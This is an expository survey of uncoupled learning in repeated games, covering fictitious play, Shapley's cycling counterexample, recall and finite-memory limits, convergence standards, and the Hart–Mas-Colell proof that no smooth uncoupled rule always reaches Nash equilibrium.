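# Uncoupled learning in games: what players must remember to reach Nash equilibrium

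## Games, Nash equilibrium and the question of how players get there

The theory of learning in games studies players who face the same strategic situation repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to what has happened so far. Its oldest question is whether they end up at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Much of the modern answer concerns uncoupled rules, under which a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth uncoupled rule that reacts only to the current state of play reaches equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds will find a pure equilibrium, in which no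 player randomises, whenever the game has one.

### Games and their equilibria

A game in strategic form has a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. When the same players play a game repeatedly, game theorists call it the stage game. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously turn their coins to heads or tails. The first player wins the second's coin if the coins match and loses his own if they differ. In the payoff table, the first player chooses the row, and his payoff comes first in each cell.

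| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses an action without randomizing, and that action is a best reply to the others' actions. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because in each of its four outcomes the loser would do better to turn his coin over.

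Players can also randomise. A mixed action assigns a probability to each action, and the player values it by its expected payoff. If the second player shows heads with probability q, then heads earns the first player 2q − 1 on average and tails earns him 1 − 2q. He is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/2. By the same calculation, the second player is willing to randomise only if the first shows heads with probability p = 1/2. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, a mixed one in which each player shows heads with probability 1/2. The first player's equilibrium probability depends on the second player's payoffs, because it must make the second player indifferent between heads and tails.

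A weaker notion is the Nash ε-equilibrium, a profile (a list of mixed actions, one per player) in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only his own mixed action. If both players show heads with probability 0.55, the first earns 0.01 on average and could earn 0.1 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.09. The second loses 0.01 on average and could earn 0.1 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.11. So the profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.11 or more.

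Hart and Mas-Colell use a slightly larger game with a single pure equilibrium in their 2006 paper. Each of two players picks α, β or γ. If neither picks γ, they are playing matching pennies again, with 0 for a loss. The first player gets 1 when the two actions match, and the second gets 1 when they differ. If only one player picks γ, that player gets 0 and the other gets 1. If both pick γ, both get 1, the highest possible payoff, so (γ, γ) is an equilibrium. It is the only pure one, because in every other combination one player gets 0 and could get 1 by switching. The game has ties, because all three actions give a player 1 against γ. A generic game, in the sense used here, has no such ties, so each player always has exactly one best reply to the others' pure actions. Matching pennies is generic. Almost any small change in the payoffs breaks a tie, so most games are generic.

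### Existence without a route

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. In his short proof, one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in it is a best reply to the other profile. The profiles that counter a given one form a convex set, because a mixture of best replies is again a best reply. Since payoffs are continuous, if a sequence of profiles converges and the profiles that counter them also converge, the second limit counters the first. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a profile that counters itself, and that profile is an equilibrium.

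This argument compares profiles and establishes that one of them has the right property, but it doesn't explain how players who start elsewhere would get there. Economists have often simply offered an assurance that they will. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, put the common defence of the concept, in the face of proofs that equilibria are hard to compute, as "despite all, the players will eventually get there". That claim needs a theory of how players behave over time. Nash had offered the beginnings of one in a "mass-action" interpretation, which the essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes. It concerns large populations, and Nash thought it "unnecessary to assume that the participants have full knowledge" of the game's structure.

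### Play over time

In discrete time, each player picks an action in every round, perhaps at random, and then sees what the others picked. Hart and Mas-Colell use the word "strategy" only for a player's plan for the whole repeated game, which assigns a mixed action to every possible history of play.

A process is a Markov chain if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state. The state might be the actions of the last round, or of the last several rounds. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. For example, if both players in the three-action game above pick α, β or γ with equal probability in every round, and an umpire freezes play the first time (γ, γ) comes up, the frozen state is absorbing. The chance of reaching it is 1/9 in each round, so the chance that play is still going after 50 rounds is (8/9)⁵⁰, about 0.3 per cent, and it keeps falling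 towards zero. By the same reasoning, if a chain has finitely many states and can reach an absorbing state from each of them, it eventually does so with probability one. The example relies on the umpire to recognise the Nash equilibrium, which no player can do alone because each can check only whether he himself is best-replying.

In continuous time, the players adjust their mixed actions gradually. The state x lists all their probabilities, and a differential equation ẋ = F(x) gives the direction and speed of change at each state. A rest point is a state where F(x) = 0, so a process that starts there stays there.

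Whether a process that starts near a rest point returns to it depends on the Jacobian matrix J, the table of partial derivatives of F at that point. The entry in row k and column l is the rate at which the velocity of coordinate k changes as coordinate l changes. A small displacement y from the rest point approximately follows ẏ = Jy. A displacement along an eigenvector of J stays on the same line and changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. It shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. If λ is complex, its imaginary part makes the displacement rotate, and the sign of its real part determines whether the displacement shrinks or grows. The rest point is stable if all eigenvalues have negative real parts, but a single eigenvalue with a positive real part drives almost every nearby path away. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of J, the sum of its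 diagonal entries, so if the trace is zero, the real parts cannot all be negative.

The simplest example moves straight toward the equilibrium x*, following ẋ = x* − x. Its Jacobian is the negative identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are −1 and the distance to equilibrium shrinks like e^(−t). Hart and Mas-Colell mention this rule in 2003 to show that convergence alone is easy to arrange in games with a single equilibrium. But the rule requires knowing x* in advance, and x* depends on every player's payoffs.

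A more plausible rule is the replicator dynamic, which comes from both evolutionary biology and learning theory. The probability of each action grows at a proportional rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's current average payoff. In matching pennies this gives ṗ = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and q̇ = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1). The Jacobian at the equilibrium has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are i and −i. Their real parts are zero, so the eigenvalue test doesn't determine stability. But the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is constant along every path, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. Over each full circuit p and q both average exactly 1/2, so their long-run averages converge to the equilibrium while the probabilities themselves keep cycling.

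### Where simple rules succeed

The best-known learning rule, fictitious play, is older than Nash's theorem. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Brown proposed it in 1949 as a computer algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the observed frequencies as a fixed mixed action, and plays a best reply to it. After k rounds with observed frequencies x̂(k), the update is x̂(k+1) = (k·x̂(k) + e)/(k + 1), where e puts weight 1 on the action just played. Players still choose pure actions, so only the frequencies can converge to a mixed equilibrium. A continuous-time relative, the best-response dynamic, moves the state towards the current best replies: ẋ = BR(x) − x.

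*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists the classes of games in which fictitious play is known to converge. Robinson proved convergence for zero-sum games in 1951, and Miyasawa did so in 1961 for two players with two actions each, under a particular rule for breaking ties. In 1996 Monderer and Shapley added games with identical interests and potential games. In a potential game, a single function changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action, so any switch that raises the player's payoff also raises the function. In 2005 Berger added most two-player games in which one player has only two actions.

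Even in zero-sum games, the frequencies may not converge to a single equilibrium. Robinson's theorem establishes only that they approach the set of equilibria, which may contain more than one point. Moon proved that if a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size and all of them use every action, then the player's frequencies, if they start outside the region, never converge to any one of those strategies, however the players break ties.

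Hart and Mas-Colell observe that a game's membership in one of these special classes can itself reveal information about the other players. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows his own payoffs also knows his opponent's, because they are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

### Where they fail

Theorists once conjectured that fictitious play would converge in every game. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, a RAND memorandum of 1963 that appeared in print in 1964, disposed of the conjecture with a game of three actions per player:

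| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's action, while the column player wants to be one step behind the row player, with 3 counting as the step before 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. If fictitious play starts at (1, 1), the column player eventually switches to 3, the row player follows, and play runs through (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to (1, 1).

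If the runs in each cell stayed about equally long, the frequencies would even out despite the cycle. Shapley showed that the runs grow exponentially. He worked with a class of games in which the row player's payoffs against column i are aᵢ > bᵢ > cᵢ. During a run of (1, 1), the lead of the row player's action 1 over action 3 grows by a₁ − c₁ per round. During the run of (1, 3) that follows, this lead shrinks by only a₃ − b₃ per round, and the row player does not switch until it is gone. The second run must therefore last at least (a₁ − c₁)/(a₃ − b₃) times as long as the first. The product of the six such factors around the cycle is greater than 1.

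In the game in the table, b and c are equal, so this bound gives only a factor of 1, but a finer calculation by Shapley shows that the runs still grow exponentially. Each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The most recent run always makes up about a third of the whole history, so the frequencies keep swinging. They approach a hexagon around the equilibrium and never come close to the equilibrium itself. The failure to converge does not depend on how players break ties or on exact payoffs, and Shapley noted that the differential-equation version of the process also fails to converge.

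The players jointly earn more in the cycle than at equilibrium. In every cell of the cycle, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, for a joint payoff of 1 per round. At equilibrium each expects 1/3, for a joint payoff of 2/3. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) trace a line of work that treats the hexagon, now known as the Shapley polygon, as a better prediction of play than the unstable equilibrium.

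Later work showed that Shapley's game was not an isolated case. Crawford (1985), in *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria*, gave another negative result for players who gradually raise the probability of actions that do well. In 1993 Jordan built a smaller example, with three players and two actions each, in which fictitious play again circles a unique mixed equilibrium. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed in 1995 that the long-run averages of the replicator dynamic trace the same polygons as fictitious play in Shapley's and Jordan's games. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) cites a numerical example, found by Cowan in 1992, in which fictitious play is chaotic.

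Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that fictitious play can fail even without a conflict of interest, in certain games where the players' problem is to coordinate. In those games, rules that eventually forget the past and include small random perturbations led the players to coordinate with probability one.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the negative results from Shapley onwards concern rules that move players, roughly speaking, towards higher payoffs. The pursuit of higher payoffs was therefore a plausible cause of the failures. In Shapley's game, each of the six switches raises the payoff of the player who makes it from 0 to 1 and lowers the other player's from 1 to 0, which gives the other player a reason to switch next. Perhaps players who were less eager to improve, or who followed a rule that did not aim at higher payoffs,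 could avoid this cycle. The counterexamples could not settle this, because each covered only the rules it was built for. By 2003 nobody had shown whether some other way of adjusting, still based on a player's own payoffs and the observed play of the others, would lead to equilibrium in every game.

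## What players know, what they remember and what counts as convergence

To decide whether any adjustment rule leads to equilibrium in every game, one must specify what players may know, how much of the past they may use, and what counts as convergence. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell specified what players may know with the notion of an uncoupled rule. They specified most of the rest in 2006.

### Uncoupled rules

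Take the players and their action sets as given, so that a game is simply a list of payoff functions U = (u₁, …, u_N). In continuous time, the most general rule lets player i's mixed action change in a way that depends on the current state x and on the whole list. Hart and Mas-Colell call the rule uncoupled if only the player's own entry matters:

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ) for every player i.

Player i may respond to everyone's current mixed actions and to all of his own payoff function, including his payoffs at action combinations that nobody is playing. He may not respond to the payoff function uⱼ of any other player j. So if he has the same payoff function in two games, he must adjust the same way in both whenever the state is the same. Hart and Mas-Colell defend the restriction by remarking that it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it.

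A small change to matching pennies tests whether a rule is uncoupled. Suppose the second player gets 3 instead of 1 when he shows heads against tails. If the first player shows heads with probability p, the second now expects 3 − 4p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, so he is indifferent at p = 2/3. The first player's equilibrium probability has moved from 1/2 to 2/3, although his own payoffs have not changed. The rule ẋ = x* − x, which moves straight to the equilibrium, fails the test. At p = q = 1/2, it leaves the first player where he is in the original game but moves him at speed 1/6 in the altered one. The best-response dynamic passes because the first player's best replies to q depend only on his own payoffs. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic also pass, because they determine how he moves without using the second player's payoffs.

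Because the test compares games, uncoupledness is a property of a rule for a whole family of games. It has no content in a single game, since anyone can follow the instruction "show heads half the time" without looking at a payoff table. Whether a rule is uncoupled also depends on the family. On the family of zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, moving straight to x* is an uncoupled rule, because each player can work out x* from his own payoffs. The altered game above falls outside that family, and it causes trouble because only one player's payoffs changed.

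In discrete time, the counterpart is what Hart and Mas-Colell call a strategy mapping, which assigns each player a repeated-game strategy in every game U, f(U) = (f₁(U), …, f_N(U)). The mapping is uncoupled if fᵢ(U) = fᵢ(uᵢ), so that player i's mixed action in round t depends only on uᵢ and the past actions a(1), …, a(t − 1) of all players. It may include shared conventions, such as an order in which to try action combinations, as long as no player needs another's payoffs to follow his own instructions. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, explain that some such condition is necessary because one could otherwise tailor the rule to each game, which would reduce the theory to equilibrium selection.

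Uncoupledness concerns what players know at the start. A player may draw any conclusions he likes from what he then sees in play. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, treat actions as messages that can carry information about payoffs from one player to another. They compare uncoupledness to "distributed" computation in computer science, "privacy-preserving" procedures in mechanism design and "decentralized" ones in economics.

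### Players who see only their own payoffs

A completely uncoupled rule gives the player much less information. As Babichenko (2012) defines it in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, the player knows only his own action set and the history of his own actions and payoffs. Foster and Young call such rules "radically uncoupled". Talebi (2013) points out in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* that the player need not know how many other players there are, or his own payoff function beyond the payoffs he has received.

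Suppose the first player in matching pennies shows heads and loses a coin. Under an uncoupled rule, he knows that his opponent showed tails and that tails would have won. Under a completely uncoupled rule, he knows only that he lost a coin with heads this time, and he has to try tails to find out about it.

Some rules lie in between. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, write learning rules in the form ẋᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, pᵢ), where the vector pᵢ lists what each of the player's actions would currently earn on average. The replicator dynamic has this form. The player does not need to know his payoff function or the others' mixed actions, but he must be told the average payoff to every action, including those he is not using.

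Without that information, a completely uncoupled player cannot tell whether an action he has stopped trying has become better. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore expect any positive result for such players to require experimentation even at an apparent equilibrium. For stationary rules, this experimentation rules out the strongest kinds of convergence.

### Recall and memory

Uncoupledness does not limit how much players remember, how well they calculate or how eagerly they pursue their own payoffs. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) observe in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* that if it is the only restriction, players can find a pure equilibrium by exhaustive search. They could, for instance, go through all the action combinations in an agreed order and use extra rounds to show one another who was best-replying. The problem becomes difficult when players have limited memory.

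A strategy has R-recall if, after the first R rounds, the player's mixed action depends only on the actions played in the last R rounds. Under 1-recall he sees only the last round, which Jaggard and colleagues also call "historyless". The player recalls which actions were played but not the probabilities with which they were chosen, and Hart and Mas-Colell apply this even to his own past randomisation. If he tossed a coin last round to choose between two actions, he recalls the action he played but not the coin toss.

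A strategy with R-recall is stationary if it is the same function of the last R rounds at every date. Neither limited recall nor stationarity implies the other. "Show heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds" needs no recall but is not stationary. "Show the side you did not show last time" produces the same alternation with 1-recall and does not depend on the date.

Finite memory is a broader notion than finite recall. A player with finite memory acts according to an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. In *Uncoupled automata and pure Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2010) defines an automaton by a set of states, a starting state, an action function that gives a mixed action for each state, and a transition function that gives the next state, perhaps at random, from the current state and the actions everyone has just played. In the uncoupled case, the player's automaton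 depends only on his own payoff function.

Every stationary R-recall strategy is a machine of this kind. Its states are the possible records of the last R rounds, and after each round the machine drops the oldest entry and adds the newest. A game with |A| action combinations has |A|ᴿ such records. Matching pennies has four combinations, so recalling two rounds takes 16 states.

A machine with only two states can do something that no amount of recall can. Let a player in matching pennies show heads for certain until his opponent first shows tails, and from then on toss a fair coin in every round. The machine needs one state for "no tails yet" and one for "tails has occurred". Now compare two histories:

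- Both players have shown heads in every one of R + 1 rounds.
- The opponent showed tails in the first round, and both players then showed heads for R rounds, the first player's coin having come up heads each time.

The last R rounds of the two histories are identical, so an R-recall strategy must prescribe the same mixed action after both. The machine prescribes heads for certain after the first history and a coin toss after the second. No R-recall strategy can reproduce this, however large R is, because the event the machine has stored can lie arbitrarily far back. The randomisation matters because, if the player had switched to tails for certain, his own last action would have revealed the stored event, and one round of recall would have been enough.

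Fictitious play requires more than finite memory. After k rounds, an observed frequency can be any multiple of 1/k from 0 to 1, so the number of possible records grows without limit. Foster and Young describe such a rule as stationary with respect to a summary of the past. In fictitious play the summary is the observed frequencies, and the player always responds to the same frequencies in the same way.

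### Why the date matters

A rule that depends on the round number can satisfy the definition of uncoupledness but defeat its purpose. Hart and Mas-Colell note that a player could signal his payoff function through his actions in the first T rounds, and that players could use non-stationary rules to convey any amount of information this way.

Every two-player game with the actions α, β and γ has nine action combinations, and the players agree on an order for them. In round k, each player plays α if his action in the k-th combination is a best reply to the other's action there, and β if it is not. After nine rounds, both know which combinations are pure equilibria. In round 10 they play the first equilibrium on the list, and from round 11 onwards each repeats his previous action.

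Each player uses only his own payoffs, needs to recall at most nine rounds and never randomises, yet play reaches a pure equilibrium by round 10 in every such game that has one. With a longer opening, the players could spell out their payoffs digit by digit and each compute the same approximate mixed equilibrium. The scheme works because players know the round number, so they can read an α in round 3 as an answer about the third combination and an α in round 30 as an ordinary move.

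Stationary rules give players no calendar outside their own memory, but players can still signal to each other. In Babichenko's deterministic machines, which have no calendar, players use some of their moves to tell a neighbour that the current combination of actions is not an equilibrium. The machines stay in step because they all begin in designated starting states, and they need extra states for the signalling. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, explicitly count as memory everything a player keeps for a later round, including a clock. Their players exchange quantum states instead of ordinary actions. One of their impossibility results also requires that a player with a dominant strategy keep to it once he has played it, because otherwise he could use the first round to show the other player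 the answer.

### What it means to arrive

The strictest standard is almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium, which means that, with probability one, the players eventually settle on a single pure equilibrium and play it in every later round. In the discussion-paper version of the 2012 article, Babichenko uses a weaker standard, which requires only that the share of rounds in which the players are at some pure equilibrium tend to one. Suppose the players stay at a pure equilibrium except that one of them deviates in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Play then meets the weaker standard, with six deviations in the first million rounds, but it never settles.

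A game such as matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, so play cannot settle on it and something else has to converge. One candidate is each player's long-run frequencies of play, which Hart and Mas-Colell call the empirical marginal distributions. Suppose the players alternate between (heads, heads) and (tails, tails). Each shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but the first player wins every round instead of breaking even on average.

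The joint frequencies, the shares of rounds in which each combination occurs, show this pattern. For them to converge to an equilibrium, the frequency of each combination must approach the product of the players' equilibrium probabilities, which is 1/4 for all four combinations here. The alternating players play two of the combinations half the time each and never play the other two. If they instead cycled through (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails) and (tails, heads), each frequency would converge to 1/4. But each move would be predictable from the last few, and in every round the loser could have gained 2 by turning his coin over.

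Convergence of behaviour probabilities excludes the cycle as well. A behaviour probability is the probability that a player chooses an action in round t, given the history through round t − 1. In the cycle it is always 0 or 1, while equilibrium requires 1/2. If the behaviour probabilities converge to an equilibrium, the joint frequencies converge to it too, by the law of large numbers, because the players randomise independently in each round. The converse is false, because the joint frequencies in the cycle also converge to the equilibrium.

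The probabilities one assigns to future play depend on how much of the history one conditions on. If a random draw decides where in the cycle the players begin, someone who knows the rule but has not watched any play will give every combination a probability of 1/4 in every round, while someone who has watched knows what comes next. Hart and Mas-Colell obtain a result of the first kind for recall-based rules, conditional on the history up to some random time, and distinguish it from convergence of the behaviour probabilities.

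The remaining standard lets players leave equilibrium, provided they are seldom away. *Regret testing* proves as its main theorem that at every sufficiently late date, the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Talebi also lists a version for single histories, in which the process spends at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds in the desired set. Even under convergence in probability, where the chance of being away shrinks to zero, the players may never stop leaving. Suppose they play their equilibrium mixed actions, except that in each round t, independently of other rounds, they abandon them for that round only with probability 1/t. The expected number of departures in the first T rounds then grows roughly like the logarithm of T, and with probability one the departures go on forever.

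This last standard constrains how players behave in a typical round, which convergence of frequencies does not, so it is not simply the weakest of the set. In the four-step cycle, for example, the joint frequencies match equilibrium exactly, but the players' behaviour is never near it.

The memory players need also depends on whether the target is an exact or an approximate equilibrium. Once a player's own payoff function is fixed, his finite machine can produce only finitely many mixed actions. In matching pennies, however, his equilibrium probability can take any value in an interval as his opponent's payoffs vary, and the machine cannot produce all of those values. With finite memory, the behaviour probabilities can therefore be made to approach only ε-equilibria. Germano and Lugosi reached exact equilibria almost surely with a rule based on players' own past payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell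 cite this result as an example of what non-stationary strategies with unbounded recall can do.

In continuous time the state consists of the players' mixed actions, so when the state converges, behaviour does too. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell considered families of games in which every game has a single equilibrium. They called a rule Nash-convergent if the equilibrium is a rest point and the path from every starting point converges to it. They also required F to be continuously differentiable and all eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the equilibrium to have negative real parts.

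Other authors vary these requirements. Biggar and colleagues first require only that every path end at some equilibrium. This allows rules under which a path starts close to an equilibrium and makes a long detour before ending at one. To exclude such rules, they also require a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the path reaches equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma require only local convergence, meaning convergence from starting points near the equilibrium. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) concerns non-asymptotic stability, under which paths that start close to an equilibrium stay close but need not approach it. In matching pennies, for example, the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium.

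The starting point also matters in discrete time. Jaggard and colleagues require a procedure to succeed from every possible record of the last R rounds, whereas Babichenko's machines start in states their designer chooses.

The table sorts the main results on uncoupled rules by these distinctions. "Possible" means some rule succeeds in every game, or, for pure equilibria, in every game that has one. All the rules are stationary except the one in the last row.

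| Deterministic or random | What players retain | Kind of convergence | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, smooth, continuous time | Current mixed actions | Mixed actions to the exact equilibrium | Impossible | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Deterministic, continuous time | Current mixed actions and extra internal variables | Mixed actions, from nearby starting points | Possible for many individual games, but not with one rule for all | Toonsi and Shamma |
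| Deterministic | Last round | Play to a pure equilibrium | Impossible | Jaggard and colleagues |
| Deterministic | Last three rounds, or two if every player has at least four actions | Play to a pure equilibrium | Possible | Jaggard and colleagues |
| Random | Last round | Play to a pure equilibrium | Impossible, except in special classes such as two-player generic games | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Random | Last two rounds | Play to a pure equilibrium | Possible | Hart and Mas-Colell |
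| Random | Last R rounds | Marginal or joint frequencies to an ε-equilibrium | Possible | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Random | Last R rounds | Behaviour probabilities to an ε-equilibrium | Impossible for small ε | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Random | Finite memory | Behaviour probabilities to an ε-equilibrium | Possible | Hart and Mas-Colell |
| Random, completely uncoupled | Current mixed action and recent average payoffs | Near equilibrium most of the time | Possible for two players | Foster and Young |
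| Random, completely uncoupled | Unbounded recall and the date | Behaviour probabilities to an exact equilibrium | Possible | Germano and Lugosi |

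## The 2003 theorem: no smooth uncoupled rule always reaches equilibrium

The 2003 impossibility result concerns the smooth, deterministic rules at the top of the table. Hart and Mas-Colell considered only games with a single equilibrium, where a rule has only one target and convergence should be easiest. They asked whether an uncoupled rule could meet four conditions in every game of a family: it is deterministic and responds only to the current state, it is continuously differentiable, the equilibrium is a rest point to which every path converges, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts. The last condition, called hyperbolic stability, makes nearby paths approach the equilibrium exponentially fast.

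They found a game Γ₀ such that no uncoupled rule meets all four conditions on any family of games that contains a neighbourhood of Γ₀. An ε-neighbourhood consists of all games whose payoffs differ from those of Γ₀ by less than ε at every combination of actions, and ε can be any positive number, however small. The theorem therefore applies even if the players know one another's payoffs to within a thousandth. The conditions do not require players to choose best replies or seek higher payoffs, so the theorem also covers rules that do neither.

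The paper contains two such games, one with three players who have two actions each and one with two players who choose points in a disc.

### Jordan's game

The three-player example is the game that Jordan had used in 1993 against fictitious play. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. Player i's payoff depends only on his own action and that of the next player round the circle:

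| | Next player shows heads | Next player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player i shows heads** | 0 | aᵢ |
| **Player i shows tails** | 1 | 0 |

In Jordan's own game a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1. Hart and Mas-Colell let each aᵢ vary slightly around 1.

In equilibrium, all three players randomise, so each must be indifferent between heads and tails. They cannot all show a definite side, because three players in a circle cannot each mismatch the next one. If player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, player 3 must show heads for player 2 to mismatch him, but then player 3 matches player 1. If even one player shows a definite side, the player who wants to mismatch him has a single best reply and also shows a definite side. The same reasoning applies round the circle, so all three would show a definite side, which is already ruled out.

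Let xᵢ be the probability that player i shows heads. Player 3 expects a₃(1 − x₁) from heads and x₁ from tails, which are equal when x₁ = a₃/(a₃ + 1). The same calculation for the other players gives xᵢ = aᵢ₋₁/(aᵢ₋₁ + 1), where a₀ means a₃. So each game in the family has exactly one equilibrium, and in Jordan's game every player shows heads with probability 1/2.

If a₃ rises to 1.1 while a₁ and a₂ stay at 1, player 1's equilibrium probability of showing heads becomes 1.1/2.1, about 0.524, while the other players' probabilities stay at 1/2. As in the altered matching pennies, the number that changed his probability appears only in another player's payoff function. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong call it a hidden parameter.

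### Why player 1 has to stand still

Suppose some uncoupled rule met all the conditions. Write f₁(x₁, x₂, x₃) for player 1's velocity under that rule in Jordan's own game. The contradiction comes from comparing this game with its neighbours:

1. Choose any number y close to 1/2, and consider the game with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = y/(1 − y). Its equilibrium is (y, 1/2, 1/2).
2. The equilibrium is a rest point of the rule in that game, so player 1's velocity there is zero.
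3. Player 1 has the same payoff function in that game as in Jordan's. Since the rule is uncoupled, he has the same velocity at the same state in both, so f₁(y, 1/2, 1/2) = 0.
4. This holds for every y close to 1/2. In Jordan's game, then, player 1 stands still along a whole line segment. If a₃ can take any value from 0.9 to 1.1, the segment runs from x₁ = 0.474 to x₁ = 0.524.

At (0.52, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's game, player 1 should return to 1/2 to reach equilibrium. But the same state is the equilibrium of the game with a₃ = 1.083, which player 1 cannot tell apart from Jordan's game. A rule that moved him back to 1/2 in Jordan's game would therefore also move him away from equilibrium in the other game.

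Since f₁ is constant along the segment, its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero at the equilibrium. Varying a₁ instead gives the same result for player 2, and varying a₂ gives it for player 3. Every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is therefore zero. Its trace is then also zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts. This contradicts the last of the four conditions and proves the theorem for Jordan's game.

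One can also vary a₂ and a₃ together. If a₁ = 1, a₂ = x₃/(1 − x₃) and a₃ = x₁/(1 − x₁), the equilibrium is (x₁, 1/2, x₃), and player 1's payoffs are still those of Jordan's game. He therefore stands still whenever player 2 is at 1/2, wherever he and player 3 are in the neighbourhood. To first order, only a displacement of player 2 can move him. The Jacobian has just three entries that may differ from zero:

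| Derivative of | with respect to x₁ | with respect to x₂ | with respect to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | 0 | c | 0 |
| **f₂** | 0 | 0 | d |
| **f₃** | e | 0 | 0 |

If (v₁, v₂, v₃) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then cv₂ = λv₁, dv₃ = λv₂ and ev₁ = λv₃. When c, d and e are all non-zero, multiplying the three equations and cancelling v₁v₂v₃ gives λ³ = cde. The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of cde, which lie 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part.

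If cde = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1/2 ± 0.866i. One such rule has c = d = e = 1, so each player leans further towards heads when the next player leans towards heads. If all three start at 0.51, their common displacement grows like e^t while it is small.

If cde = −1, the eigenvalues are −1 and 1/2 ± 0.866i. When c = d = e = −1, each player moves away from the action the next player favours, which is the direction that raises his own payoff. A displacement common to all three now dies out like e^(−t), but differences between the players rotate and grow like e^(t/2). One full turn takes about 7.3 units of time and multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 38. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong find the same eigenvalues for gradient play, in which each player moves in the direction that raises his payoff fastest, in a version of the game with quantum states for actions. The replicator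 dynamic in Jordan's game has c = d = e = −1/2, so players spiral outwards, although under the same dynamic in matching pennies they circle at a constant distance from equilibrium.

The argument gives a weaker result for two players than for three. For two-player games near matching pennies, it gives a Jacobian with zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries c and e, so the eigenvalues satisfy λ² = ce. Their real parts again cannot both be negative, but if ce is negative, both are zero and the equilibrium need not repel nearby paths. With three players and cde different from zero, some eigenvalue must have a positive real part, and almost every nearby path moves away from the equilibrium.

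### The disc game

The failure can occur even when players are not indifferent at equilibrium. In Jordan's game every player is indifferent there, so his own payoffs give him no reason to return if he drifts. But the failure also occurs in the disc game, whose equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by moving away alone.

Two players each choose a point in a disc of radius 1. Player i's payoff is −|xᵢ − φ(xⱼ)|², where xᵢ is his own point, xⱼ is the other player's point and φ is a continuous function from the disc to itself. His only best reply is therefore φ(xⱼ). Hart and Mas-Colell choose φ so that φ(z) = 2z near the centre and φ(φ(z)) equals z only at the centre. In equilibrium x₁ = φ(x₂) and x₂ = φ(x₁), so x₁ = φ(φ(x₁)), and both players must be at the centre. There are no mixed equilibria, because each player has a single best reply even when the other chooses at random.

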